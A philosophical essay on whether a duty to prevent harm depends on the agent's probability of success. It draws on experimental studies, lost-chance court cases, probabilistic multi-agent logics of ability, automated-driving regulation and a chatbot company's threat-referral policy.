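Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012) use two tests of feasibility. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule something out. Soft constraints, such as economic or cultural conditions, make it more or less feasible without ruling it out. If we apply this to rescues, only a hard constraint would cancel a duty. A low chance of success would count against a rescue in proportion to how low it was, and the agent would have to weigh it along with the burdens.

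That arrangement handles the novice well. She has no duty to win, but she does have a duty to take a chance of freeing the hostage when doing so is no burden. This brings the duty close to one of attempting, in Broersen's sense of choosing the option with the best chance. But the arrangement doesn't settle how much burden a small chance justifies, and someone who has to say in advance which rescues a machine must attempt would still need to decide that.

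### The lifeguard and the two swimmers

Defenders of the principle often claim that it is part of ordinary moral thinking. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested this claim in eight experiments with U.S. participants recruited online. The fourth is close to the beach example. Forty-one people read about Jessica, a lifeguard who sees two swimmers about to drown. They are so far apart that she physically cannot rescue both. She rescues one, and the other drowns.

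Participants then chose the best of four descriptions of whether she had a duty to rescue both swimmers and whether she was physically able to. Ninety-three per cent answered that she had the duty but was not able to fulfil it. In a separate question, ninety-five per cent agreed that she was "literally unable" to rescue both. Average agreement that she deserved blame was low, at 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7.

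The other experiments gave similar results. In one, a man alone in a park sees a girl drowning in a pond but can't save her because his legs are paralysed. When the paralysis was sudden, about 88 per cent of participants said that he ought to save her but couldn't. When he had been paralysed since birth, 95 per cent gave that answer, as did 95 per cent in a version where no human being could have swum fast enough. Participants treated blame differently. In an experiment about a man who misses an airport appointment because of a car accident, 85 per cent of one group said that he was obligated but unable, while 97 per cent of another said that he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can", and suggest that philosophers may have confused the two.

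Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, argue that the four options were misleading. In their view, "obligated, but not able" is simply the best summary of a story in which a man makes a promise and then has an accident. A participant can choose it without thinking that the obligation survives the accident. They tested this in several ways:

- They repeated the airport experiment with the original wording, and 88 per cent chose "obligated, but not able". When the options instead read "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5 per cent said he was obligated.
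- With the original connectives but the order reversed, so that the inability came first, the figure was 47.5 per cent.
- They asked 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that the man was *still* under the obligation after the accident. Twenty-three said no.

They then ran the lifeguard story again with 42 people, who chose whether Jessica was or wasn't "still obligated" under the circumstances. This time 79 per cent said she wasn't. Of the nine who said she was, most explained that she should at least try to save both swimmers.

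Kurthy and colleagues used a story about a paralysed playground worker and some broken glass to test whether "because" and "even if" pushed participants towards the researchers' preferred answer. Without those words, 84 per cent said that he wasn't obligated to remove the glass, compared with 88 per cent with them. So the connectives alone can't explain the reversal, though the new wording also added "under these circumstances" to both options and "still" to the one that said he was obligated.

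Timing can't explain all the original results either. Buckwalter points out that the man paralysed since birth was never able to save the girl, so participants couldn't have meant that he was obligated only until he became unable. Kurthy and colleagues repeated only the sudden-paralysis version of the pond experiment. In their study, 73 per cent said that the man wasn't obligated, and about half of the rest seem to have thought that he was just frightened and could overcome his fear.

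Buckwalter describes the findings of several research teams as overwhelming evidence against the principle, but one of the studies he cites had more mixed results. Chituc and colleagues asked about a man who has promised to meet a friend at the cinema and can no longer get there in time. Participants tended to agree that he ought to be there if he had deliberately waited until it was too late, and to disagree if his car had broken down. Their judgements about what he ought to do followed their judgements of blame, as Bradley's account of the blaming "ought" would predict. Together, the experiments neither clearly support nor clearly refute the principle, but they show that people's answers depend heavily on whether the wording leads them to describe a role, assign blame or say what someone must do now.

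Jessica's case is further complicated because she could have saved either swimmer but not both. Gardner notes that a person may be able to perform each of two rival actions without being able to perform them together. In the schema, with nothing to stop her reaching whichever swimmer she chooses, she has a duty to prevent each drowning but no duty to prevent the outcome "somebody drowns". A participant who thinks she owes each swimmer a rescue might well say she has "a duty to rescue both". The experiments didn't separate that judgement from the belief that she has a duty to do the impossible.

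Buckwalter and Turri did not test any chance of success between zero and one. In every story about inability, the agent has no chance. The able rescuer they included was a man who could swim fast enough to save a girl, and 83 per cent of participants said that he was morally obligated to. The results therefore don't show whether people believe in a duty to save someone when the chance of success is one in ten, or whether the duty gradually weakens as the chance falls.

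In the explanations that Kurthy and colleagues collected, several participants replaced the duty to save with a duty to try, and one gave as a reason that we don't know whether Jessica would fail. Kurthy and colleagues also found more "obligated" answers in the stories with graver consequences, and they suggest that people become more hopeful about the outcome when the stakes are high. If so, some participants had replaced a zero chance with a small one and thought that this was enough for a duty. The numbers are far too small to settle whether they did. A better test would give Jessica a 1, 10 or 50 per cent chance of reaching the second swimmer and ask separately whether she must save him and whether she must try.

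### Lost chances in the courts

Courts have to deal with intermediate chances, and some use a threshold. But they usually ask separately whether someone had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach caused the harm, and how much they should pay. A threshold that suits one of these questions may be wrong for another.

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority*, a 13-year-old boy injured his hip when he fell from a tree. The hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days, and he developed a permanent disability. There was a 75 per cent chance that he would have developed it even with a prompt diagnosis. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the full damages for the 25 per cent chance he had lost, but in 1987 the House of Lords ruled that he could recover nothing for it. Casebriefsco's case summary, *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, puts the full damages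 at £46,000 and records that the authority admitted negligence. Because of that admission, the judges didn't have to decide whether a 25 per cent chance was enough to give the hospital a duty.

In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently dismissed a man's cancerous lump as harmless, which delayed his treatment by nine months. His chance of disease-free survival fell from 42 to 25 per cent, according to e-lawresources' *Gregg v Scott*. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. Black's *Ghost of a chance* explains that a claimant must generally prove causation on the balance of probabilities, that is, show that the negligence more likely than not caused the harm. Compensation for a lost chance would be an exception to this rule. Because the patient's chance was only 42 per cent at the outset, he would probably not have survived free of disease even with prompt treatment.

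The rule has a strange effect when a doctor repeats the same mistake many times. If 100 patients each have a 55 per cent chance of recovery and neglect removes it, all 100 can show that the neglect probably prevented their recovery. All can therefore claim full damages, although about 45 would not have recovered even with proper care. If each had a 45 per cent chance instead, none could claim anything, although the neglect would have prevented about 45 of them from recovering.

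Lord Nicholls, who dissented, objected to this difference. In a passage that Oxford University Press quotes in its commentary on the case, he argued that a patient who loses a 45 per cent prospect suffers just as real a loss as one who loses 55 per cent. He added that the doctor is in breach of duty in both cases. One could accept this second point and still side with the majority, because a rule about who pays doesn't determine what the doctor should have done.

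The schema would get the doctor's duty wrong if it used the courts' threshold. With θ at 0.5, the doctor would count as unable to prevent harm to a patient who had a 42 per cent chance of surviving free of disease even with prompt treatment, and so would have no duty to treat the cancer. No judge in either case suggested that doctors may neglect patients whose chances are worse than even.

Stevens (2005), in *Gregg v Scott*, a comment written on the day of the judgment, notes that Lord Hoffmann would treat chances that depend on a human decision differently from chances that depend on physical facts. Stevens is sceptical of this distinction, and recalls an older judge's remark that a man's state of mind is as much a matter of fact as his digestion. Views of ability disagree on the same point, since some let the robot use a probability for the lifeguard's response and others allow probabilities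 only for floats and currents.

Not every court has insisted on the balance of probabilities. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a delay in diagnosing lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. The Supreme Court of Washington State allowed the claim to go to a jury. The loss of 14 percentage points was slightly smaller than the 17 in *Gregg*, so the courts reached different results because they applied different rules.

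### Duties to prevent in international law

Two international courts have addressed the duty to prevent harm more directly, in cases against states that had failed to stop other people from causing it. In *E and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights considered a local authority that had failed to protect children from abuse by their mother's partner. The court held that it was enough that the authority had failed to take reasonably available measures with a "real prospect of altering the outcome" or reducing the harm. It did not require proof that the abuse would have stopped if the authority had acted properly.

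A "real prospect" requires much less than a probability above one half, though the court gave no figure. The test excludes hopeless measures, and whether any other measure was required depends on what was reasonable. This is roughly the standard that the argument from deliberation supports, with an added limit on burdens.

The International Court of Justice held in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), which concerned the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, that states must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide. A state doesn't breach this duty merely because the genocide happens, but a state that did nothing can't defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk.

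One of the court's reasons was that several states, each doing its part, might together have prevented what none could have prevented alone. This reasoning removes the excuse that the robot and the lifeguard each had. With θ at 0.1, neither had a duty under the schema, because each correctly expected the other to stay put. Under the court's rule, each would have to do what it reasonably could, even if its own efforts would not have been enough.

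The court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, but refused to order financial compensation. Compensation would have required showing with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had complied. The likelihood of success therefore affected what Serbia owed afterwards, but a low likelihood would not have released it from the duty to act. A rule for the beach could work the same way. A serious risk to the swimmer would trigger the duty, and the robot would have to take whatever reasonable steps offered a real prospect of helping. The ability clause would no longer include the threshold θ.

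## How the probability model changes what counts as preventable

Even with θ removed from the ability clause, we still need probabilities to judge whether a risk is serious and whether a measure has a real prospect of helping. Those judgements depend on how other people will behave, what the agent can see and remember, and how long it has to think. We can find out how much each factor matters by returning to the schema, holding θ at 0.2 and changing one part of the model at a time.

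### The chance that the lifeguard acts

Let p be the chance that the lifeguard acts, and suppose for simplicity that p doesn't depend on what the robot does. If the robot calls, the swimmer's chance of drowning is 0.05p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 − 0.55p. If it waits, the chance is 0.9 − 0.4p. If it uses the float, the chance is 0.3 whatever p is.

| p | Risk if the robot waits | Risk if it calls | Best action | Duty with θ at 0.2 |
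|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.325 | float | no |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.27 | call | no |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.215 | call | no |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.1875 | call | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.105 | call | yes |

Calling becomes the best action when p passes about 0.55, but the robot has no duty until p reaches about 0.73. Two observers who put p at 0.7 and 0.75 therefore disagree about whether the robot may do nothing, even though they agree that calling is better than throwing the float and nearly agree on how much good a call would do.

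Settling a disagreement that small takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the lifeguard has answered 80 of the last 100 calls. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.71 to 0.87, so even a hundred calls don't rule out a value too low for a duty. Few lifeguards have a record of 1,000 calls, but with the same success rate over that many, the interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.82, and every value in it is high enough for a duty.

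### When the evidence supports only a range

In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) point out that different weather centres often give different chances of rain for the same place and time. They therefore let the probabilities in a model vary within limits and ask whether an agent keeps its ability under every permitted set of values. In an interval model, for example, each probability has a lowest and a highest value.

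For the schema, we can define a robust harm level. Let Ω be the set of predictions that the evidence leaves open:

R(Ω) = min over σ of max over ω in Ω of P(h | σ, ω)

If p lies between 0.7 and 0.95, a call leaves a risk between 0.0775 and 0.215. The robust harm level is the more cautious upper figure, 0.215, so the robot has no duty. If the robust harm level were instead calculated from the middle of the range, it would be about 0.146, and the robot would have a duty.

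This definition connects two of the views of ability. If Ω contains a single prediction, R is the predicted harm level. If Ω allows any p from 0 to 1, R is 0.3, the guaranteed harm level. Assuming the worst about the lifeguard is therefore equivalent to having no evidence about him, and each improvement in the evidence moves R towards the predicted harm level.

Berthon and colleagues' main example has two companies that share a river. At each step, a company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. The water quality rises if both treat their waste and falls if neither does. If the quality is normal and only one company treats its waste, a rise and a fall are equally likely. Either company can therefore ensure, with probability at least 0.5, that the quality is high at the next step. If every probability in the model could be wrong by up to 0.05, neither company can guarantee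 that 0.5 chance on its own, because the true figure might be 0.45. The two together can still ensure high quality with probability at least 0.95.

What an agent can ensure also depends on whether the errors in different probabilities are connected. In another version of the river, a single unknown x, between 0 and 0.25, affects several probabilities. When only one company treats its waste, normal water becomes high-quality with probability 0.5 + x, and high-quality water stays that way with probability 0.75 − x. The company can then ensure high quality after two steps with probability at least 0.375, because an increase in x raises one probability by as much as it lowers the other. Someone who ignored the connection and used the lowest value of each would get only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A beach could have a similar connection if the wind that spoils the throw of a float also makes the lifeguard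 get up from his chair.

Berthon and colleagues do not compute the largest error a strategy can withstand, which they leave for later work. The calculation is easy in the beach example. If the prediction for p is 0.9 and nothing else is in doubt, the robot still has its duty as long as the error is no more than about 0.17.

Using the cautious figure makes ignorance an excuse. When p is between 0.7 and 0.95, calling is the best action for every value in the range, so the robot's uncertainty gives it no reason to do anything else, yet that uncertainty still removes the duty.

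The robust ability clause treats a rescuer of doubtful ability as unable, but in security, caution about ability has the opposite effect. One of Berthon and colleagues' formulas requires that an attacker has no strategy for gaining unauthorised access with probability 0.2 or more, and the robust version requires this for every permitted set of probabilities. A designer who isn't sure whether the attacker can get in must therefore plan as if it can.

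The cautious assumption is the one that guards against the more harmful mistake. If the robot calls and nobody comes, the swimmer's chance of drowning is 0.6, still lower than the 0.9 he would have faced if it had waited. So it seems reasonable to use the most favourable value in the range to decide whether the robot has a duty, and the least favourable to decide which action to take. With p between 0.7 and 0.95, the robot would then have a duty and would call. However, an agent could then have a duty that its best action may not meet, since the call might leave a 0.215 risk of drowning.

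### What the agent can see

A swimmer has gone under beside a pier, and he is equally likely to be on the east side or the west. The robot has time to search only one side. If it searches the side he is on, he has a 0.1 chance of drowning. If it searches the other side, the chance is 0.9, and if it does nothing, the chance is 0.95.

A robot that can see which side the man is on can reduce the risk to 0.1, so it has a duty to save him. If the robot can't see which side he is on, the risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, whether it picks a side or tosses a coin. Under the schema it has no duty, even though searching would nearly halve the risk, from 0.9 to 0.5.

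The robot that can't see would leave a risk of only 0.1 if it searched the side the swimmer is on, but it can't follow this plan because it doesn't know which side that is. Logicians exclude such plans by requiring strategies to be uniform, which means that a strategy must prescribe the same action, or the same lottery over actions, in any two states the agent can't tell apart. *Probabilistic ATL With Incomplete Information* (Schnoor 2009) adds this requirement to probabilistic ATL because an agent needs enough information to carry out its strategy.

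Schnoor also requires that the agent can identify which strategy to use for a given goal, and includes an operator for the stronger condition that the agent knows the strategy will succeed. The robot that can't see has enough information to follow the instruction "search the east side". This is an excellent strategy if the swimmer is there, but the robot has no way to know that.

Whether such a robot counts as able depends on which states its strategy has to work in. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, study two readings:

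- An agent has *objective* ability if some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state.
- It has *subjective* ability if some uniform strategy succeeds from every state it can't tell apart from the actual one.

Suppose the swimmer is in fact on the east side. On the objective reading, the lowest risk the robot can reach is 0.1, because "search the east side" is a uniform strategy that works. On the subjective reading, the lowest risk is 0.5, which the robot reaches by tossing a coin. With θ at 0.2, the robot has a duty on the objective reading that it would break by guessing wrong, which is hard to accept in a rule meant to tell the robot what to do.

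The subjective reading also has a fault, because it assigns no probabilities to the states that the agent can't tell apart. If the robot were 99 per cent sure that the swimmer was on the east side, searching there would leave a risk of 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108, but the subjective figure would still be 0.5. The driver who was almost sure that the truck was slow is excused for the same reason. A modeller can avoid this problem by starting the game earlier, with a chance event that puts the swimmer on one side or the other with known probabilities.

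For groups, we must also choose how to combine what the members know. Suppose the robot saw where the man went under but can't swim, while the lifeguard can swim but didn't see. Belardinelli and colleagues require the pair's strategy to succeed in every state that either of them can't rule out, so the lowest risk they can reach is 0.5. An earlier logic they discuss pools the members' knowledge, which would lower that to 0.1. Pooling is reasonable if the robot can shout. Schnoor represents communication as a move in the game, so whether the pair is able to save him depends on whether the model includes a shout and leaves time for it. Schnoor also lets a coalition agree on strategies before the game starts. If two bathers must pull the same one of several ropes, they can't count on choosing the same one in silence, but they can if they agreed on the red rope that morning.

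### An agent that could have looked

Looking can also be a move in the game. Suppose the robot can turn on a lamp to see which side the swimmer is on, but the delay adds 0.05 to his risk wherever he is. The strategy "look, then search where he is" is uniform because the robot can tell the two states apart after looking. This strategy leaves a risk of 0.15, so the robot has a duty before it knows where the swimmer is.

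An agent that doesn't look is no more excused than the robot that let its battery run down. An analysis that started the game at the search would miss this.

The robot has an excuse if looking would take too long or reveal too little. If the delay would raise the risk by more than 0.1, the risk would end up above θ. If there is no delay but the lamp gives only a murky view, the robot is excused unless the view indicates the correct side at least seven times in eight. If nothing suggested that anybody was in the water, the estimated danger would probably be below θ, so the default clause wouldn't be satisfied and the robot would have no duty to start looking.

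### Memory and coin tosses

Now suppose there is time for several searches. Each search is certain to save the swimmer if it is on the correct side, and otherwise does him no harm. A robot that remembers which side it has searched can then search the other, so two searches are enough to remove all risk.

*Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) considers agents without this kind of memory, whose choices depend only on what they currently observe. If the water looks the same after each search, a forgetful robot with a fixed plan searches the same side every time and leaves a risk of 0.5, no matter how much time it has. If it tosses a coin before each search, the risk is 0.25 after two searches and 0.125 after three. So with θ at 0.2, a robot with a memory needs time for two searches to be able to save him, a forgetful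 one with a coin needs time for three, and a forgetful one without a coin is never able to.

In a similar example from the 2024 paper, Ann and Bob guard a forest. Each looks after two zones but can cover only one at a time, and the attacker, Carol, learns when she has hit an unprotected zone. If the guards are forgetful and follow a fixed plan, she can attack the same gap whenever the situation recurs. If they choose at random, she can't be sure where the next gap will be.

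Which facts an agent remembers can matter more than how many it remembers. Suppose a robot sees a swimmer go under on the east side, and then fog hides everything for an unknown length of time before the robot can start searching. It only has to remember "east". A robot that instead keeps a record of its last hundred observations may find that they all show fog. Berthon and colleagues use an example with this structure in their 2026 paper to prove that a memory with a fixed number of internal states can do everything a record of the last k observations can, and some things no such record can, however large k is.

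Another way to limit strategies is to require them to be simple. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, use "natural" strategies, which are ordered lists of rules. The agent goes down the list and follows the first rule whose condition holds. Conditions can refer to the past, and the size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions. In their example, a voter checks an electronic ballot with seven rules, one of which is to cancel the vote if a signature fails the check. A list for the beach might be:

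1. If someone is in trouble and you haven't called the lifeguard, call him.
2. If someone is in trouble and the lifeguard hasn't moved, throw the float.
3. Otherwise, keep watching.

Researchers study such lists because people find complex plans hard to design and carry out, and machines with little memory or computing power can't use arbitrary strategies either. The lists suit the ability condition because a rescue plan with ten thousand special cases doesn't make a bystander able to save anybody, even if it would work perfectly for someone who could remember it.

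### What a computer can decide

A test of ability is only useful if somebody can carry it out. A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer in every case after a finite time, and undecidable if no algorithm does. For agents that can't see everything, the answer depends on which strategies the test allows:

| Strategies allowed | Difficulty of deciding whether agents are able | Result reported by |
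|---|---|---|
| unlimited memory | undecidable in general, even for a single agent | Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023 |
| no memory, no coin tosses | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023 |
| no memory, coin tosses | at most exponential time | Belardinelli and colleagues, 2024 |
| no memory, prior agreement | at least doubly exponential time in the worst case | Schnoor |
| natural strategies, no coin tosses | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Berthon and colleagues, 2024 |
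| natural strategies, coin tosses | at most exponential memory space | Berthon and colleagues, 2024 |
| limited memory, no coin tosses, small errors in the probabilities | in Σ₂ᴾ | Berthon and colleagues, 2026 |

Δ₂ᴾ and Σ₂ᴾ are classes of problems just above NP, and all known methods for their hardest problems can take exponential time. Forgetful agents that don't toss coins have a finite number of strategies, so a program can try each one by fixing it in the model, merging everyone else into one opponent and computing the worst result. With coin tosses there are infinitely many strategies, so the program can't try them all. In 2024, Belardinelli and colleagues solved this by turning the question into a statement about real numbers, namely that some probabilities for the coalition's choices make the chance of success high enough whatever probabilities the others use. Known algorithms can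 decide whether such statements are true, though slowly.

The undecidability result means that no general procedure works for every model when agents may use unlimited memory. We can still tell whether a particular robot can save a particular swimmer in some cases, such as the pier example, which involves partial sight and took one line of arithmetic to solve. A search can also sometimes confirm an ability. If one agent can get a swimmer ashore with more than the required probability, a program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one that works. If the agent can't, the program may run forever without showing that the agent has an excuse.

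A deadline makes the question decidable because it leaves only finitely many possible plans, but their number can be enormous. For example, a robot that makes one of two observations and then takes one of two actions, ten times in a row, has over 10⁶⁰⁰ possible plans.

Checking a system in parts may help. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a driverless taxi that should be able to drive so that nobody is ever killed. Instead of modelling all the traffic at once, an engineer makes a simpler assumption about the vehicles around the taxi. She checks that the taxi can do its part under that assumption, and separately that the other vehicles always satisfy it. If both checks succeed, the taxi has the ability in the full system. Jamroga and colleagues prove that their probabilistic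 versions of this method never give a false positive for agents that don't randomize their choices, even when those agents have unlimited memory and the general problem is undecidable.

Here the assumption replaces a prediction, but the engineer has to prove it rather than estimate it. An engineer can prove an assumption about other software but can hardly prove one about a lifeguard. A failed check is also weak evidence of inability, because the engineer may have chosen an unhelpful assumption. A robot shouldn't be excused from a rescue because one attempt to prove it able failed.

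### Strategies that nobody can find in time

Suppose a defibrillator is locked in a cabinet, and the code is the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number printed on the door, which is the product of two large primes. The robot can see the number, so it has all the information a uniform strategy requires, and "type the factor" is a uniform strategy that is certain to work. But the robot has no practical way to calculate the factor before the patient dies. The chess novice had the same problem, since everything she needed to work out a winning move was on the board.

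Limiting the size of a strategy doesn't exclude this case, because the code is short and easy to type but hard to find. So for "able" to mean anything useful to a rescuer, the game has to include the time spent thinking. Suppose a swimmer's risk rises by 0.01 every second. A plan that would leave a risk of 0.05 if the robot started at once leaves 0.25 if it takes 20 seconds to work out. A call that the robot can make immediately leaves 0.105. With θ at 0.2, the robot is able to save him because of the call, and the plan adds nothing to its ability.

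On this approach, a strategy doesn't give an agent an ability if the agent can't find it in time. But if the robot's makers worked out the better plan in advance and stored it, the robot can use it immediately and the risk is 0.05. If they could easily have done so but didn't, they may have no excuse, even though the robot does.

### Whose probabilities count

So far, everybody has accepted the same value of p. Belardinelli and colleagues say that the probabilities in their models can come from experiments or past observations. This leaves open whether a duty depends on the agent's own estimate, the estimate that its evidence supports, or the true frequency. Here are four robots for which these values differ. Each robot has a duty if p is 0.9 but none if p is 0.6, because at 0.6 its best action still leaves a risk of 0.27.

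| The robot | Its own p | The p its evidence supports | True p | Gives it a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the lifeguard's good record | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | evidence, true frequency |
| trusts a record that is out of date | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | own estimate, evidence |
| has seen only his few bad days | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | true frequency |
| has a lucky hunch about him | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | own estimate, true frequency |

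Using the agent's own estimate excuses the robot that ignored the record, whether it was careless or found pessimism convenient. Using the true frequency excuses the robot with the out-of-date record. That robot had every reason to think it could save the swimmer, so if it only watched, it seems odd to excuse it because of a fact it didn't know. The true frequency also gives a duty to the robot that had seen only bad days, although nothing it knew suggested it had one.

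The true frequency also depends on how narrowly we describe the situation, as it did with the lifeguards on a double shift. If we describe only this exact moment, the lifeguard either will act or won't, so p is 1 or 0, and the robot's duty depends on what he was actually going to do. De Giacomo and colleagues' passive responsibility depends on the same fact. Objective ability at the pier similarly depended on where the swimmer actually was.

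Basing the probability on the evidence avoids these results, but it implies that the robot with the hunch had no duty to call, even though it believed a call would save the swimmer and did nothing. I don't find this a strong objection. We can think badly of that robot for what it was willing to let happen without holding that it had a duty. As before, the evidence has to include whatever the robot could easily have found out.

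We can still check the estimates against the true frequency afterwards. If a robot puts p at 0.6 on a thousand occasions and lifeguards act on 900 of them, its estimates are too low and it is being excused too often. This check is harder if lifeguards mostly act because somebody calls them, as they do on real beaches. A robot with a low estimate has no duty to call, so it may never produce the evidence that would show its estimate is wrong, and somebody else would have to make the test calls.

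## What these choices mean for an AI system's duties of rescue

Automated cars and chatbots already operate under written rules about which harms the system, or the company running it, is expected to prevent. The rules don't use the schema, but writing them required the same kinds of choices, including whose abilities count and how much danger calls for action.

### The careful driver as a yardstick

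*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering within its lane at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can use them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic. An active system must not cause any "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. It must also avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another.

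Both clauses are about collisions involving the car itself, so neither creates a duty to rescue strangers. But the first contains an ability condition written for a machine, which regulators had to make testable.

An annex to the regulation describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver, which serve as reference drivers. Engineers can run a model through a situation, such as another car cutting in, and see whether it crashes. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it too.

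Slides from 2020 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, on the website of SIP-adus, a Japanese programme on automated driving, give a simpler rule for the same situation. Once the other car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

u / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where u is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula fits a car that keeps closing for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Such a car covers 0.35u + u²/12 metres of the gap before the two speeds match, and dividing that distance by u gives the time.

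At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the system has to avoid the crash. If it cuts in 10 metres ahead, this rule requires nothing, although the same braking would reduce the impact speed from 36 to about 17 km/h, and braking at 7.7 m/s² would avoid the crash. Other parts of the regulation partly cover this case. The clause on safely avoidable collisions applies to a car that can brake that hard, and the regulation defines an emergency manoeuvre as one meant to avoid a collision or make it less severe.

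Using a reference driver solves the problem in the snowy junction example, where a car bore less responsibility the worse its brakes were. Under the regulation, a manufacturer can't excuse a crash by pointing to slow sensors, because the car is judged by what a careful driver would have done, not by what the car itself could do. The regulation also doesn't excuse a car that can react faster than any human but fails to do so, because the clause on safely avoidable collisions refers to the system's own abilities.

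The results still depend on which driver the engineers simulate. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) recommends fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, so the simulated driver can begin to brake gently before the danger is plain. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested the regulation's two models on 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in on a real driver. One model generally braked later than the humans had, and it crashed in three of the 38. Using that model as the benchmark would classify those three crashes as unpreventable, although real drivers had prevented them, and would excuse an automated car that failed to prevent them, just as a low θ excused the robot.

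"Foreseeable" also needs a definition, and it limits the duty to dangers likely enough to plan for, much as the default clause does. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022) proposes calculating which collisions meet each description. Regulators working on newer rules seem to be moving towards giving manufacturers more freedom. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* keeps the competent and careful driver as a general comparison. It lets manufacturers choose how to apply that comparison as long as they explain their choice, so two manufacturers could classify the same crash differently.

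The method could be used at the beach, where we could judge a robot's ability by what a competent lifeguard would achieve in its place. It works less well for a task that no human has done, such as reading the conversations of 100 million strangers, because there is no careful human reader to simulate.

### Signs of danger in a conversation

Some chatbot users describe plans to hurt other people, and some describe wanting to kill themselves. The company that runs the chatbot isn't the one threatening harm, so any duty it has to intervene is the kind of duty to prevent harm that the schema describes.

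OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such cases in ChatGPT. The company trains the chatbot to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, but still to discuss violence for factual or historical purposes. Automated systems scan what users write, and trained staff read the conversations that the systems flag. The staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a fuller investigation. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

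The rules for suicide and self-harm are different. ChatGPT gives the user details of local crisis services, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress. The document mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

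One plausible reason for the difference is that showing a helpline number to somebody who doesn't need it does little damage, so the chatbot can do it on weak evidence. A police visit can do a lot of damage, and people who expect one may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would then lose its chance to direct them to help.

Even a gentle measure, such as alerting a parent, works only if the system carries it out. A report by the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on teenagers' accounts, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* (October 2026).

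Different agents can take these measures. The chatbot can refuse, give advice or, under the changes that CNA describes, end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence. The staff can compare conversations and call the police, who can visit someone's home. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown says that a chatbot, unlike a psychiatrist, doesn't form an opinion of the person while talking to them, so he thinks that detection needs a separate system.

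A chatbot with no way to contact anybody can't prevent much harm, so the ability clause would excuse it from most rescues. Its developer has no such excuse, because it decided which abilities to give the chatbot. A developer that left out a reporting channel to avoid the duty would be like the robot that let its battery run down.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

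O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, so the company closed the account and told nobody. Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that several reviewers had urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

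By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before staff can find a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. The threshold therefore determined whether the company referred the account.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes what it does after finding a danger. In an earlier post, quoted in CP24 (2026), it wrote that if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, "we *may* refer it" to the police (emphasis added). Its April 2026 policy says that it notifies the police.

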